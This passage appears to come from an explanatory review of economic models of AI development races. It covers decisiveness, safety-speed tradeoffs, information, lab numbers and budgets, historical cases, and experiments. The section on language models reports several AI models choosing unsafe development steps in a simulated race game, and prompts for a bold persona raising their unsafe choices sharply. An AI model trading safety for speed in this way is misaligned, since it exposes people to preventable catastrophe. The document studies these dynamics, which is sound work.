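Here a₁ is the team's highest possible chance of success, given its technology, and b₁ measures how hard the research is for that team. Otherwise this is the ratio formula with r = 1, which works like a lottery where each dollar buys a ticket and some tickets belong to nobody.

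A moderate decisiveness of 1 wouldn't normally drive the weaker team out. It drops out here because Naudé and Dimitri make the unusual assumption that each team maximises its chance of winning and cares about money only in that it must expect to break even. A team therefore raises its budget until it expects no profit.

Suppose the prize is 100, b is 20 for both teams, and the highest chance of success is 80 percent for the stronger team and 70 percent for the weaker. The stronger team avoids a loss as long as the two teams together spend no more than 60, while the weaker team's limit is 50. The stronger team spends 60, wins 60 percent of the time and makes no profit. The weaker team would lose money at any budget, so it stays out. It would stay out even if it were only slightly less capable. If the two teams were exactly equal, they could divide the spending in any proportion.

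If the stronger team wants profit instead, it would spend only 20 on its own, which leaves plenty of room for a rival. In the new equilibrium, the weaker team spends 41.25 and wins 41 percent of the time, while the stronger team spends 8.75 and wins 10 percent of the time. If both teams want profit, both compete, spending about 18 and 13.5. Naudé and Dimitri derive the case in which only the stronger team seeks profit and note that the weaker team may then enter. Their prediction that few teams will compete therefore depends mainly on the assumption that the strongest team will spend as much as it can without expecting a loss.

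As evidence, they cite US patent applications in machine learning, which Amazon, IBM and Google dominated at the time, and they estimate that there were at most about half a dozen serious contenders. But high fixed costs or a shortage of experts would also keep teams out, whatever the decisiveness. Patent counts are also a weak measure of who is competing, since some labs publish their work or keep it secret instead of patenting it. OpenAI, for example, was not among the three dominant applicants.

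### What people do in the laboratory

Experimenters can set r, which nobody can do in a real industry. In a 1989 experiment, which Baye and colleagues discuss in the 1994 article, Millner and Pratt had pairs of people compete for a prize worth $8. The table compares average spending per person with the theory's prediction.

| Decisiveness r | Theory | Observed | Observed total as a share of the prize |
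|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $2.00 | $2.24 | 56% |
| 3 | about $3.90 | $3.34 | 84% |

People spent about 50 percent more at the higher decisiveness (r = 3), while theory predicts a 95 percent increase. Millner and Pratt originally compared spending at r = 3 with the $6 given by the simple formula, and took the difference as strong evidence against the theory. Baye and colleagues showed that this was the wrong benchmark, because participants who each spent $6 would lose money on average. The test is still imperfect because participants could add to their spending over a short period, but the theory assumes they choose once, at the same time.

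*A survey of experimental research on contests, all-pay auctions and tournaments* (Dechenaux, Kovenock and Sheremeta, 2012) reviews many more experiments of this kind. Overspending is common when each dollar works like a lottery ticket and in all-pay auctions with more than two bidders, but it is less consistent in all-pay auctions with two. One possible reason is that people value winning itself as well as the prize money. Theory may therefore predict the direction of an effect correctly but understate how much rivals spend.

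Evidence on whether followers give up is mixed. Zizzo (2002) tested the model from Harris and Vickers's 1987 paper, *Racing with uncertainty*. Leaders invested more than followers only when the followers were far behind. The race did not become a monopoly as the gap widened, and investment mostly did not change with the gap as the model predicts. Zizzo concluded that the evidence gave the theory only limited support.

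Kassab and Xie's experiment came out closer to the theory. They had 94 people play 470 races under the rules described above, some from the start and some from halfway. Players who began with a head start won about 95 percent of the time. These are the average points that players bought per round, out of a maximum of two:

| Position in the round | Longer races | Shorter races |
|---|---|---|
| Tied | 1.65 | 1.76 |
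| Ahead | 1.47 | 1.54 |
| Behind | 0.84 | 0.96 |

The order matches the theory's prediction, but followers kept spending when most of them should have quit. The averages slightly overstate this mistake because they include rounds with a gap of one point, in which some effort makes sense. Leaders also spent more than they needed to, probably because their rivals hadn't quit. The differences between positions mostly grew in the second half of each session, which suggests people were learning.

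Luck may explain the difference between the two experiments. Kassab and Xie's race had none, so a player who was two points behind could work out that the leader could always stay ahead. In Zizzo's race progress was uncertain, so a follower had more reason to hope. Breitmoser and colleagues (2010), whose experiment Kassab and Xie summarise, ran races for a series of prizes and found that players responded less to changes in the rules than the standard theory predicts. A theory that allows for mistakes fitted their results better.

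Changing the prize has a similar effect to changing decisiveness. Kassab and Xie also describe an experiment by Aghion and colleagues (2018) in which stronger competition in the product market led firms that were level to invest more in research and firms that were behind to invest less.

Players in laboratory experiments are usually students competing for a few dollars over an hour or two. They have no investors and cannot hire away a rival's staff. These experiments are good evidence on how people respond to the incentives in the formulas, but they don't measure r in any industry.

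### What firms do

Studies of real industries have found less racing than theory might suggest. *Racing to Invest?* (Cockburn and Henderson, 1994) examined data on individual drug discovery programmes at ten large pharmaceutical companies. If these companies were racing, each should respond strongly when a rival raises its spending in the same field, but Cockburn and Henderson found little sign of this. A company's research was also more productive when its rivals were doing well, which suggests companies learned from each other's results.

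In drug discovery, several companies can often sell similar medicines for the same disease, so coming second may still pay well. A weak response to rivals could therefore mean either that spending had little effect on who came first or that first place was not worth much more than second, and the study can't separate these explanations.

*An Empirical Exploration of a Technology Race* (Lerner, 1997) studied the disk drive industry from 1971 to 1988. Progress there is easy to measure because better drives store more data in the same space. Firms that trailed the technological leader were more likely to innovate than the leader, the opposite of what the discouragement effect predicts. One likely reason is that a firm that fell behind in one generation of drives could still compete for the next. Another is that the leader's new drives would take sales from its existing ones.

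## Is a race more dangerous when a small lead decides it?

A race is usually more dangerous when a small lead decides it. The rivals in the last section could get ahead only by spending more, but a developer can also get ahead by skipping precautions. If a small lead decides the race, skipping a few may be enough to win. In most models, the danger therefore rises as the lead needed to win shrinks. But when luck matters more, a careless developer that is behind has a better chance of winning, and in some races this outweighs the benefit of a weaker incentive to skip precautions.

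### When the best performer always wins

Armstrong and colleagues modelled the extreme case, in which the team with the best performance (capability minus safety) always wins. Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities, the leader is 0.45 ahead, and enmity is 0.9, so that each team gets 1 if it wins safely, 0.1 if its rival wins safely, and 0 if there is a disaster.

In equilibrium, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.5 and the laggard chooses 0.05. These choices lower the leader's performance by 0.5 and the laggard's by 0.05. Because the leader starts 0.45 ahead, the two tie, and the leader can win by reducing its safety very slightly. The leader's AI then has a 50 percent chance of causing a disaster.

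The laggard won't cut its safety level below 0.05, because below that it would rather lose. If the leader wins, its AI works half the time. A working AI built by the leader is worth 0.1 to the laggard, so losing is worth 0.05 on average. Winning with a safety level of 0.05 is worth the same.

The leader would do worse if it were any safer. If it raised its safety level to 0.6, the laggard could overtake it at a safety level of 0.14, and would want to, because winning would be worth 0.14 to the laggard and losing only 0.06. The leader would then get just 0.014, because the laggard's AI would be unlikely to work and the leader would gain little even if it did.

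The leader's safety level is the gap divided by enmity, up to a maximum of 1, and the laggard's is that number multiplied by (1 − enmity). With an enmity of 0.9, a leader that is 0.9 ahead can be completely safe. If the gap is 0.09, its safety level falls to 0.1, and if the teams are equal, both choose zero and disaster is certain. The laggard never wins unless the teams are equal, but it makes the race dangerous because the leader has to guard against what it might do.

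### What luck changes

Emery-Xu and colleagues keep these payoffs but choose the winner using the logistic formula with decisiveness m, so the better performer is more likely to win, but not certain to.

Two equal teams are the simplest case. Suppose both choose the same safety level and m is 10. If one team cuts its safety by 0.01, its chance of winning rises by 2.5 percentage points, but its AI becomes slightly less likely to work if it does win. At a high safety level the cut is worthwhile, because winning is worth a lot more than losing. At a low safety level neither outcome is worth much, so there is less to gain. The costs and benefits balance at

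safety level = 2 / (decisiveness × enmity)

or at 1 if the formula gives more than 1. With an enmity of 0.9, equal teams choose a safety level of 0.22 at m = 10 and 0.44 at m = 5. Below about m = 2.2, neither cuts safety at all.

Decisiveness and enmity appear in this formula only as a product, so halving either has the same effect. At m = 10, equal teams start to cut safety once enmity exceeds 0.2, and at m = 5 the threshold is 0.4. So a very decisive race can be dangerous even when the rivals are only mildly hostile.

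The equations for unequal teams have no simple solution but can be solved numerically. The table gives the chance of disaster at an enmity of 0.9 when the teams know each other's capabilities.

| Decisiveness m | Equal teams | Gap of 0.45 | Gap of 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0% | 5% | 6% |
| 5 | 56% | 44% | 15% |
| 10 | 78% | 57% | 18% |
| 20 | 89% | 59% | 14% |
| 50 | 96% | 56% | 8% |
| Infinite | 100% | 50% | 0% |

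Once the teams start cutting safety, the danger keeps rising as a small lead becomes more decisive, if the teams are equal. If one team is ahead, the danger rises at first and then falls.

### Do reckless laggards win more often?

The laggard usually takes fewer precautions than the leader, so anything that helps the laggard win makes a disaster more likely. The fall in the last two columns supports this objection to the idea that luck makes races safer.

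Suppose the gap is 0.45 and the teams keep the safety levels they would choose in a race without luck, 0.5 for the leader and 0.05 for the laggard. Their performance is then equal, so adding any amount of luck means the laggard wins half the time. The chance of disaster rises from 50 to 72.5 percent.

But the teams have a reason to change their behaviour, because cutting safety now does less to improve their odds of winning. At m = 10, the laggard raises its safety level to 0.18 and wins 21 percent of the time. The leader stays at about 0.49, so the overall risk is 57 percent, still worse than in a race without luck. At m = 5, the laggard wins 32 percent of the time, but the leader's safety level rises to 0.66 and the laggard's to 0.36, and the overall risk falls to 44 percent.

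The objection is therefore right when one team is well ahead and decisiveness falls from extremely high to merely high, but not when decisiveness falls further or the teams are nearly equal. It is also stronger if the trailing team cuts corners because it doesn't believe in the danger. Such a team has no reason to become more careful when luck matters more, so it wins more often.

### What rivals know about each other

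Emery-Xu and colleagues compare three situations. In the first, no team knows any team's capability, even its own. In the second, each team knows only its own. In the third, every team's capability is public.

They prove that risk rises with decisiveness in the first two situations, unless the risk is zero. For public information, they prove only that risk is higher when decisiveness is infinite than when it is close to zero. In their simulations, public-information risk rises sharply at first, then falls slightly once m exceeds 20. The table shows how this can happen, since the average includes races with a clear leader.

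For their main comparison they assume an enmity of 0.9 and capabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1.44. At infinite decisiveness, their formulas give these results:

| What teams know | How they choose safety | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Everyone chooses 0.8 | 20% |
| Their own capability | Capability divided by 1.9 | 49% |
| All capabilities | The gap divided by 0.9 for the leader, up to 1 | 49% |

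A team that knows nothing about its own capability can't tell whether cutting safety would change the result. It may already be far ahead or too far behind to catch up, so it gives up little safety. Emery-Xu and colleagues prove that a race between such teams is never more dangerous than one in which teams know their own capability. They regard this ignorance as a lower bound on what real competitors know, since a state usually has some idea of how to build the technology it is working on.

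When teams know only their own capability, the weak ones take the most risk. A team with a capability of 0.38 chooses a safety level of 0.2, while one with a capability of 1.14 chooses 0.6. The main danger is that both teams turn out to be weak, because the winner will then have cut safety heavily.

Making the teams' positions public has two opposite effects. When the teams are far apart, the leader learns that it has room to be careful. But teams that learn they are close give up much more safety than they would if they were unsure of each other's position.

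Which effect is stronger depends on decisiveness. Between close rivals who know each other's capabilities, a small cut in safety can decide a highly decisive race, but it does much less when luck matters more. Their safety levels therefore rise quickly as decisiveness falls. A team that doesn't know its rival's capability raises its safety level more slowly, because the rival was probably not that close and the team never expected a small cut to make so much difference. As decisiveness falls, public information therefore goes from more dangerous than private information to safer. In simulations by Emery-Xu and colleagues, the change comes at about m = 6.

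The difference above that point is modest. At m = 20, the average risk with public information is about 55 percent by the model's equations, while with private information it stays below 50 percent at any decisiveness. In the limit the two are almost the same again, as the table shows. Public information remains more dangerous in the limit only if capabilities vary more widely than assumed here. The value of 6 depends on the units of performance and the assumed enmity, so no one could look for this threshold in AI research.

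### When the loser can also cause a disaster

In the analysis so far, only the winner's precautions have mattered. But a competitor that loses may still run dangerous tests during the race. In the space race, for example, Emery-Xu and colleagues report that a US satellite launch failed in December 1957, two months before the first US success.

In an extension of the model, overall safety is a weighted average of the winner's and the loser's safety levels. Risk rises as the loser's weight grows. Suppose two equal teams know each other's capabilities, with enmity at 0.9 and decisiveness at 5. The chance of disaster is 56 percent if only the winner's safety matters and 76 percent if the loser's matters just as much.

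One reason is that each team gets less of the benefit of its own caution. A team that gives up performance to be safer lowers its own chance of winning, but its rival may still cause the disaster. Economists call this a public-good problem. Also, when the teams are unequal, the weaker one usually takes fewer precautions and is likely to lose, but its choices now affect the risk of disaster even when it does.

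This extension probably fits AI better than the original model. A company that comes second could keep developing its own system and still lose control of it. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* acknowledges this as a limitation of its model, which also ends the race when one side succeeds.

### A choice between racing and pausing

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, models two states that can each either pause, which is completely safe, or race, which carries a 15 percent risk of disaster if that state wins. The 15 percent is an assumption based on surveys of AI researchers. In this model a disaster can be far worse than losing the race, whereas in the other two models losing can be as bad as a disaster.

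The model's technological uncertainty is the inverse of decisiveness (m), so 0.1 corresponds to m = 10 and 0.2 to m = 5. The table shows how harmful a disaster has to be before two equally capable states prefer to pause. Harm is measured in multiples of the value of a safe win, and the loser gets nothing.

| A state pauses if | Uncertainty 0.1 | Uncertainty 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| its rival also pauses | 1.6 | 0.8 |
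| its rival races | 8.9 | 2.2 |

Suppose a disaster is as bad as a safe win is good, so the multiple is 1. At the lower uncertainty, both states race. At the higher uncertainty, each is willing to pause if the other does, but neither would pause alone, so they could still race out of mistrust. If the multiple is 3, mistrust can still cause a race at the lower uncertainty, but at the higher uncertainty each state pauses whatever the other does.

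Making the prize less one-sided also lowers the first threshold. At an uncertainty of 0.1, the threshold falls from 1.6 to 0.8 if a safe loser gets 30 percent of what the winner gets. Doubling the uncertainty lowers it by about as much.

The word "pause" is slightly misleading, because the option is closer to developing with every precaution than to stopping. A state that pauses can still win, and if both pause, the more capable one probably will. So the results support the claim that luck makes caution more attractive, but they don't show that states would agree to stop research altogether.

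### Does a bigger gap make the race safer?

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a bigger gap between teams makes the race safer until it is large enough for the leader to take every precaution. When luck also affects who wins, the effect of a gap depends on decisiveness (m), or how strongly a lead determines the winner. In the table for teams that know each other's capabilities, a gap of 0.9 lowers the risk from 78 to 18 percent at m = 10 but raises it from 0 to 6 percent at m = 2. The risk rises at m = 2 because equal teams take every precaution, while a team that is behind cuts its safety somewhat.

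In the model of *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, a large gap can also make the laggard more willing to race. With an uncertainty of 0.1 and a leader that is 0.3 ahead, racing raises the laggard's chance of winning from 5 to 18 percent if the leader pauses. Most of those wins would not have happened without racing, so racing is attractive unless a disaster costs at least 3.9 times the value of a safe win. For equal states, racing raises the chance from 50 to 82 percent, so most of the wins would have happened anyway, but racing adds a 15 percent risk of disaster to all of them.

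In this example, the leader prefers to pause even if the laggard races. The overall chance of disaster is then about 3 percent, because the laggard rarely wins, compared with 15 percent when two equal states race. A large gap can therefore make the laggard more reckless and still make the race safer.

Stafford, Trager and Dafoe model a race over time, whereas each side chooses only once in the models above. They found, according to Emery-Xu and colleagues, that a larger gap raises risk when enmity is high and lowers it when enmity is low. A plausible reason is that a laggard with little to fear from its rival's victory can give up, whereas one that sees defeat as a catastrophe may deploy a dangerous system early because it has no other way to win. To judge how dangerous a race is, one therefore needs to know how much the laggard fears losing and how much luck is involved, as well as the size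 of the lead.

### Experiments with people

Two experiments published in 2026 tested how players choose between speed and safety. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* paired people online and had them act as companies in the game described at the start, where each round offers a safe step or a faster, unsafe one. After the fifth round, the race had a 20 percent chance of ending each round, and tied players split the prize of 100.

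An unsafe step also earned the player more right away, but it increased the risk of a setback that would wipe out their earnings if they won. A winner who had played unsafe in every round faced the maximum risk, and one who had done so in half the rounds faced half of it. The maximum was 10 percent for 98 participants, 60 percent for 105 and 90 percent for 138.

| Maximum risk | Unsafe choices from round two on |
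|---|---|
| 10% | 64% |
| 60% | 56% |
| 90% | 56% |

Before collecting data, the researchers predicted that people would play more safely at 90 percent than at 60 percent, and that their general attitude to risk would affect their choices. The results supported neither prediction. People did play unsafe more often at 10 percent, but the researchers added that group after seeing how the first participants behaved.

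The best predictor of an unsafe choice was the opponent's last move. In a model that also accounted for the player's own last move and position, the odds of an unsafe choice were about 2.4 times as high after the opponent had played unsafe. This finding was exploratory, so it needs to be confirmed in a new experiment.

The evidence for the claim in the paper's title is weaker. In the most detailed statistical model, players who were behind were more likely to play unsafe, but that estimate applies only when both players had just played safe. It was barely significant, and it was not significant when the researchers left out each player's first choice. In a simpler model, players who were ahead were, if anything, slightly more likely to play unsafe. Unsafe steps also help a player get ahead, which makes cause and effect hard to separate.

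In the experiment, the player with more progress always won, however small the lead. Against a rival who always played safe, one unsafe step in a nine-round race was enough to take the whole prize instead of half. Even in the group with the highest risk, that step carried only a 10 percent chance of a setback, and the expected payoff was about 99, compared with 59 for playing safe throughout. The temptation to take an unsafe step was therefore strong, but because the experiment didn't vary how much a small lead mattered, it doesn't show how people would behave if a small lead didn't decide everything.

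To find that out, researchers could draw the winner at random, with odds that depend on the lead. A half-step lead could give a 52 percent chance of winning in one group and a 90 percent chance in another, with the same prize in both. They would also need to include a disaster that hurts both players. In this experiment, only the winner could suffer a setback, so players had no reason to fear an accident caused by a reckless rival.

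### Experiments with language models

*Humans Are More Diverse* compared how often seven AI language models chose the unsafe step in the first five rounds of the same game, with each model playing against copies of itself.

| Player | Unsafe choices |
|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% |
| People | 56% |
| Three Gemini models | 73% to 83% |

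The models also responded differently to risk. When the maximum risk rose from 10 to 90 percent, Gemini 3 Flash chose unsafe 54 percent of the time, down from 100 percent, while GPT-5-nano stayed between 12 and 15 percent. The average for GPT-5.4-nano was close to the human average, but people varied much more. The researchers sorted the games into eleven patterns of play. Human players showed all eleven, while most models kept to a few.

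These results may be better evidence about prompts than about races. Instructing a model to play a bold executive instead of a cautious one raised its share of unsafe choices by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. Poor understanding of the game was also a problem. The researchers gave their main comprehension test to Qwen2.5-7B, which was not among the seven models. It recalled the rules correctly 97 percent of the time, but correctly updated the state of the race only 22 percent of the time and calculated expected payoffs only 17 percent of the time. When the researchers presented the same game through different stories, this model's share of unsafe choices ranged from 0 to about 33 percent.

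The player with more progress always won in this study, as in the experiment with people, so decisiveness didn't vary. Neither experiment therefore tests the main prediction of Emery-Xu and colleagues.

### Missiles, satellites and bombs

Emery-Xu and colleagues also illustrate their model with historical weapons and space programmes. Four of their cases concern what rivals knew and how far apart they were, and only one, the atomic bomb, concerns decisiveness.

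They use the missile race of the 1950s to show that secrecy is dangerous when a state believes it is far behind. In October 1957, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were "turning out missiles like sausages". The US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead, and the United States rushed to build its own intercontinental missiles. In 1961, the United States had 40 of them and learned that the Soviet Union had only 4.

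This explanation fits the start of the build-up better than the rest. The United States had more than 1,000 missiles by 1965, so it built the vast majority of them after it discovered its mistake. The case also involves making more copies of a weapon, which Emery-Xu and colleagues themselves distinguish from a race to invent one. The number of missiles also doesn't measure how many precautions either side gave up.

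They cite the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty as an example of a large gap that everyone knows about. States such as Argentina and Brazil, which had the technical ability to build nuclear weapons, chose not to race against powers that were far ahead. But treaty members also received help with civilian nuclear technology and faced retaliation if they built a bomb. Either the help or the threat of retaliation could explain their restraint without a capability gap. These states also stayed out of the race, whereas in the model both states take part and choose only how carefully to do so.

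South Africa is their example of rivals that are close but don't know it. It secretly assembled a nuclear weapon in 1979 and had built five more by 1990, without prompting rivals to build their own. This is consistent with the idea that secrecy can prevent a race. But it is odd to call South Africa close to the capable leader when the superpowers had been building nuclear weapons for decades. It is also unclear which rival would have raced if it had known about the weapons.

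The space race better fits the fourth case described by Emery-Xu and colleagues. The United States had given its satellite programme a low priority, but sped it up after the Soviet Union publicly launched Sputnik in October 1957. The United States launched its own satellite four months later. This supports the claim that a visible, narrow lead makes a rival hurry. There is little evidence on safety, and Emery-Xu and colleagues concede that this race was probably less risky overall than many others.

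Emery-Xu and colleagues base their case for decisiveness on the atomic bomb. As the main scientific uncertainties shrank, the United States raised spending on the project to 0.4 percent of national income by 1944, and scientists stopped publishing their results. In 1945 the project went ahead with the first nuclear test, although the physicist Edward Teller had feared that an explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Emery-Xu and colleagues see this as a state giving up safety because effort had become more likely to win the race.

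The timing is uncertain even in their account. They write that US scientists began to conceal their results around 1940, but also that American, Soviet and German scientists published major findings as late as 1942. A state can also keep its results secret and still take every precaution. The project's scientists investigated Teller's fear and concluded that such a disaster was improbable.

A simpler explanation for higher spending is that a government at war will pay more for a weapon once it is confident the weapon can be built, even if no rival is working on one. Fear of Germany clearly mattered at first, and Albert Einstein later said he would have done nothing for the bomb had he known Germany would fail to build one. But Emery-Xu and colleagues also cite Daniel Ellsberg's observation that the project kept taking unnecessary risks after it was clear that Germany would lose the war, when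 the race could no longer explain them.

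## How do more rivals and more money change the speed and risk of the race?

Most of the races in the last section had two competitors with fixed resources. In a real industry, new companies can enter and investors can give each company a bigger budget. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) studies both changes. In its model, each company splits limited resources between speed, which raises its chance of reaching artificial general intelligence (AGI) first, and safety, which delays AGI but lowers the risk of "doom", a catastrophe that hits everyone.

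They find that when more firms divide a fixed pool of resources, the industry puts more of it into speed, so AGI comes sooner and is more likely to end in doom. Giving each firm more resources always makes AGI arrive sooner, but it makes AGI safer when there are few firms and more dangerous when there are many.

An example with invented numbers gives the same result. Suppose AGI takes a single random discovery, and a lab's chance of making it in any year is proportional to what the lab spends on speed. Its chance of being first is then its share of all spending on speed, which is the ratio formula with r = 1. The risk that a lab's AGI causes doom equals the share of its budget that it spends on speed. A lab gets 100 if it wins safely, 0 if a rival wins safely, and −100 if the winner's AGI causes doom. Labs discount the future at 5 percent a year. A lab that spent its whole budget on speed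 would take ten years on average to make the discovery with a small budget, and two years with a large one, which is five times as big.

| Labs | Risk of doom, small budgets | Risk of doom, large budgets | Value of AGI's arrival to each lab, small budgets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20.7% | 14.5% | +59 |
| 2 | 23.2% | 21.4% | +15 |
| 3 | 25.0% | 25.0% | 0 |
| 5 | 27.3% | 28.2% | −13 |

A single lab with a large budget spends 14.5 percent of it on speed, and AGI takes about 14 years on average. When five labs split the same total budget, they spend 27.3 percent of it on speed, so AGI takes about 7 years and the risk nearly doubles. They spend more on speed because each lab can improve its odds of winning at the others' expense.

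With five labs, each has about a 15 percent chance of a safe win and faces a 27 percent chance of doom, so all of them would prefer that AGI never arrived. They race anyway because a lab that dropped out would still face the risk from the other four. Dziuda says in a UChicago Harris article (2026) that firms "may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins".

Bigger budgets make labs more careful when there are fewer than three of them, and push them towards speed when there are more than three. The effect changes direction at three labs, where the value of AGI's arrival is zero. With fewer labs, AGI is good for each of them on average, so speed has the added benefit of bringing it forward. If large budgets will bring AGI soon anyway, hurrying saves less time, so the labs can be more careful. With more than three labs, AGI is bad for each of them on average, so caution has the added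 benefit of postponing it. Large budgets shorten the delay that caution can achieve, so the labs shift towards speed.

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that the direction changes at the same point, the market size above which AGI has a negative expected value for the firms racing to build it. The threshold of three labs is specific to the invented numbers, and it also depends on treating safety as a share of the budget. If the absolute amount spent on safety mattered, bigger budgets would buy more safety, and the change would come at a larger number of labs. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues assume that speed raises the chance of being first, so their model provides no evidence on how strong that link is.

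### Three labs and a common rule

Gan models the race with numbers that are nearly all assumed. The model covers a takeoff period, which begins when AI can automate machine learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab's computing power doubles every six months and is divided among research, safety and customers. The safety share stays at 5 percent, so a lab that wants to speed up its research has to take computing power from its customers.

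With a research elasticity of one half, a lab that puts half its computing power into research finishes in 18 months. If all three labs do this, the chance of catastrophe is 75 percent. The 18 months and 75 percent are judgments from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group.

Going slower usually makes takeoff safer in this model, because safety researchers learn at a steady rate and know more by the time the most capable systems arrive. But it also means living longer with the dangerous systems that already exist. Gan calls the net benefit the "value of a month", which is how much one more month of delay reduces the cumulative hazard, the total danger over the whole period. When labs put half of their computing power into research, an extra month reduces that hazard by about 8.3 percent.

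Whether a lab accepts the delay depends on what it loses:

- Discounting makes a reward that comes a month later worth 0.25 percent less.
- The contest makes a month of lost ground cost about 2.5 percent of the lab's expected reward. A month's lead or lag changes its chance of winning the prize by about 5 percent of that chance, and half of its expected reward comes from the prize.
- The shared hazard multiplies both losses by three. Each lab creates a third of the danger, so a lab that slows down alone gets only a third of the safety that all three would get by slowing down together.

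A racing lab therefore accepts another month only if that month is worth at least 8.25 percent, or (0.25 + 2.5) × 3. Under a common rule that sets one research share for all labs, they all slow down together and none loses ground, so 0.25 percent is enough. The table shows what happens when Gan removes each force. The 37-month figure is calculated from Gan's formula for arrival dates.

| Forces at work besides discounting | Value needed to accept a month's delay | Computing power used for research | Takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe |
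|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contest and shared hazard | 8.25% | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Contest only | 2.75% | 3.1% | 37 months | 33% |
| Shared hazard only | 0.75% | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Neither (common rule) | 0.25% | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

Research continues even when it gets only 0.06 percent of a lab's computing power. That computing power grows about 2,900-fold in 69 months, so by the end the research share alone is more than the lab's entire stock at the start. The calculation assumes that labs keep buying chips at this rate while their models hardly improve, which their investors might not accept.

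The common rule lowers the chance of catastrophe by 69 percentage points. Removing the contest first lowers it from 75 to 12 percent, which is 91 percent of the total reduction. If Gan removes the shared hazard first, the chance falls to 33 percent, and removing the contest then accounts for only 39 percent of the total reduction. The contest's average share over the two orders is 65 percent. The order matters because the contest and the shared hazard multiply each other, so neither accounts for a fixed share of the risk.

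The result also depends on how dangerous takeoff is. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25 percent instead of 75, the contest accounts for 69 percent of the reduction when it is removed first. Its average share is 44 percent, so on average the shared hazard accounts for more of the racing than the contest does.

### Where the contest sensitivity comes from

Gan fitted the contest sensitivity of 0.075 to an assumed research share of 50 percent and did not estimate it from real labs. At that share, a month is worth 8.3 percent. Discounting and the shared hazard explain only 0.75 percentage points of this, and Gan attributes the rest to the contest. If real labs hurry because they doubt the danger or have impatient investors, this method would attribute that haste to the contest too.

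We learn little about the contest from the fit, because labs could spend the same share on research whether a head start matters a lot or very little, depending on the assumed danger. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25 percent, a month is worth only about 1.7 percent at the same research share, and the sensitivity in Gan's equation falls from 0.075 to about 0.01. A one-year head start multiplies a lab's odds against a rival by 2.5 at the higher sensitivity and by about 1.1 at the lower one.

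The fit also can't separate the sensitivity from the size of the prize, because a contest twice as sensitive for half the prize share would produce the same behaviour. Even a reliable estimate wouldn't show how strongly spending decides who arrives first, because the formula gives the chance of winning a commercial prize, which a lab that arrives later can still win.

No sensitivity fits when the takeoff period is shorter than about 13 months. A shorter period has the same total danger in fewer months, so finishing a month early avoids more of it. With a nine-month takeoff, the value of a month peaks at a research share of 16 percent. A lab whose rivals chose 50 percent would do better by either slowing almost to a stop or going as fast as possible. If Gan keeps the sensitivity at 0.075 instead of refitting it, the labs put 95 percent of their computing power into research, the most the model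 allows. Gan reports that published median forecasts for the takeoff period run from 9 to 18 months, so this problem affects plausible cases.

The fit also fails if the chance of catastrophe at full speed is below about 11.8 percent, because discounting and the shared hazard would then raise labs' research share above 50 percent without any contest. Surveys of AI researchers give median estimates of 5 to 10 percent. Gan argues that the figure for a full-speed takeoff should be higher, because general estimates also cover futures without one. But anyone who puts the risk at 10 percent even for a full-speed takeoff doesn't need the contest to explain why labs race.

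### More labs or a weaker contest

Keeping the other baseline assumptions, Gan varies the number of labs and the contest sensitivity:

| Case | Computing power used for research | Takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two labs | 11% | 27.7 months | 53% |
| Three labs | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Four or five labs | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |
| Three labs, half the sensitivity | 8% | 29.4 months | 49% |
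| Three labs, twice the sensitivity | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |

Removing one of three labs has about the same effect as halving the sensitivity. Adding a lab increases the incentive to race because there is one more rival to take the prize from and each lab then creates a smaller share of the total danger.

Gan and Bueno de Mesquita et al. both find that more competitors make the race more dangerous, but they study different changes. Bueno de Mesquita et al. divide a fixed pool of resources among more firms, so each firm has less to spend. In Gan's model, a new lab brings its own computing power, so the industry's total resources grow.

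Gan's result depends on how much danger a new lab adds. In the table, the total danger at a given research share is the same regardless of the number of labs. If each lab adds a fixed amount of danger instead, the contest's effect peaks at three labs, and adding more labs can make each one slow down. Total risk still rises in every case Gan calculated, from one lab to five.

### When firms can see each other stop

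The labs in Gan's model choose a research share once and keep to it. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) lets two firms respond to each other. Both advance at the same speed until they decide to stop for good. The risk of a disaster depends on how advanced the leader's technology is, and it disappears once both firms have stopped. The firms then keep earning profits from what they have built, unless a disaster has already ended profits for both.

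If one firm stops early, its rival carries on and takes some of its business. But eventually the technology becomes so dangerous that the rival would rather stop too than pull further ahead. From that point on, a firm that stops can count on the other to follow, so if each sees immediately when the other stops, neither goes beyond this ceiling. At least one firm always reaches a floor, which is the level at which a firm would stop if its rival had never advanced at all.

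In one of their examples, the logistic formula divides the profits according to the two firms' technology levels. Its sensitivity, c, works like the decisiveness m, but it determines how the firms share the profits instead of the odds of being first. If better technology also raises a firm's income at rate b, and the hazard starts at h and grows at rate g, then

ceiling = ln((b + c/2) / h) / g

or zero if this is negative. The table uses their illustrative values, b = 0.3, h = 0.2 and g = 0.4, and adds the chance that disaster strikes before the technology reaches each level.

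| Sensitivity c | Floor | Risk by the floor | Ceiling | Risk by the ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 22% | 1.0 | 22% |
| 1 | 1.9 | 44% | 3.5 | 78% |
| 2 | 1.6 | 36% | 4.7 | 94% |
| 4 | 1.2 | 27% | 6.1 | over 99% |

When the firms are level, a more sensitive division of profits gives each a stronger reason to continue, so the ceiling, which is the worst outcome, rises. The floor rises at first and then falls, because a firm far ahead of its rival already has nearly all the profits. Greater sensitivity therefore also widens the range of possible outcomes. In one equilibrium that Fudenberg and Koh construct, both firms continue to the ceiling if c is below about 1.8. Above that, they stop at different levels, both below the ceiling.

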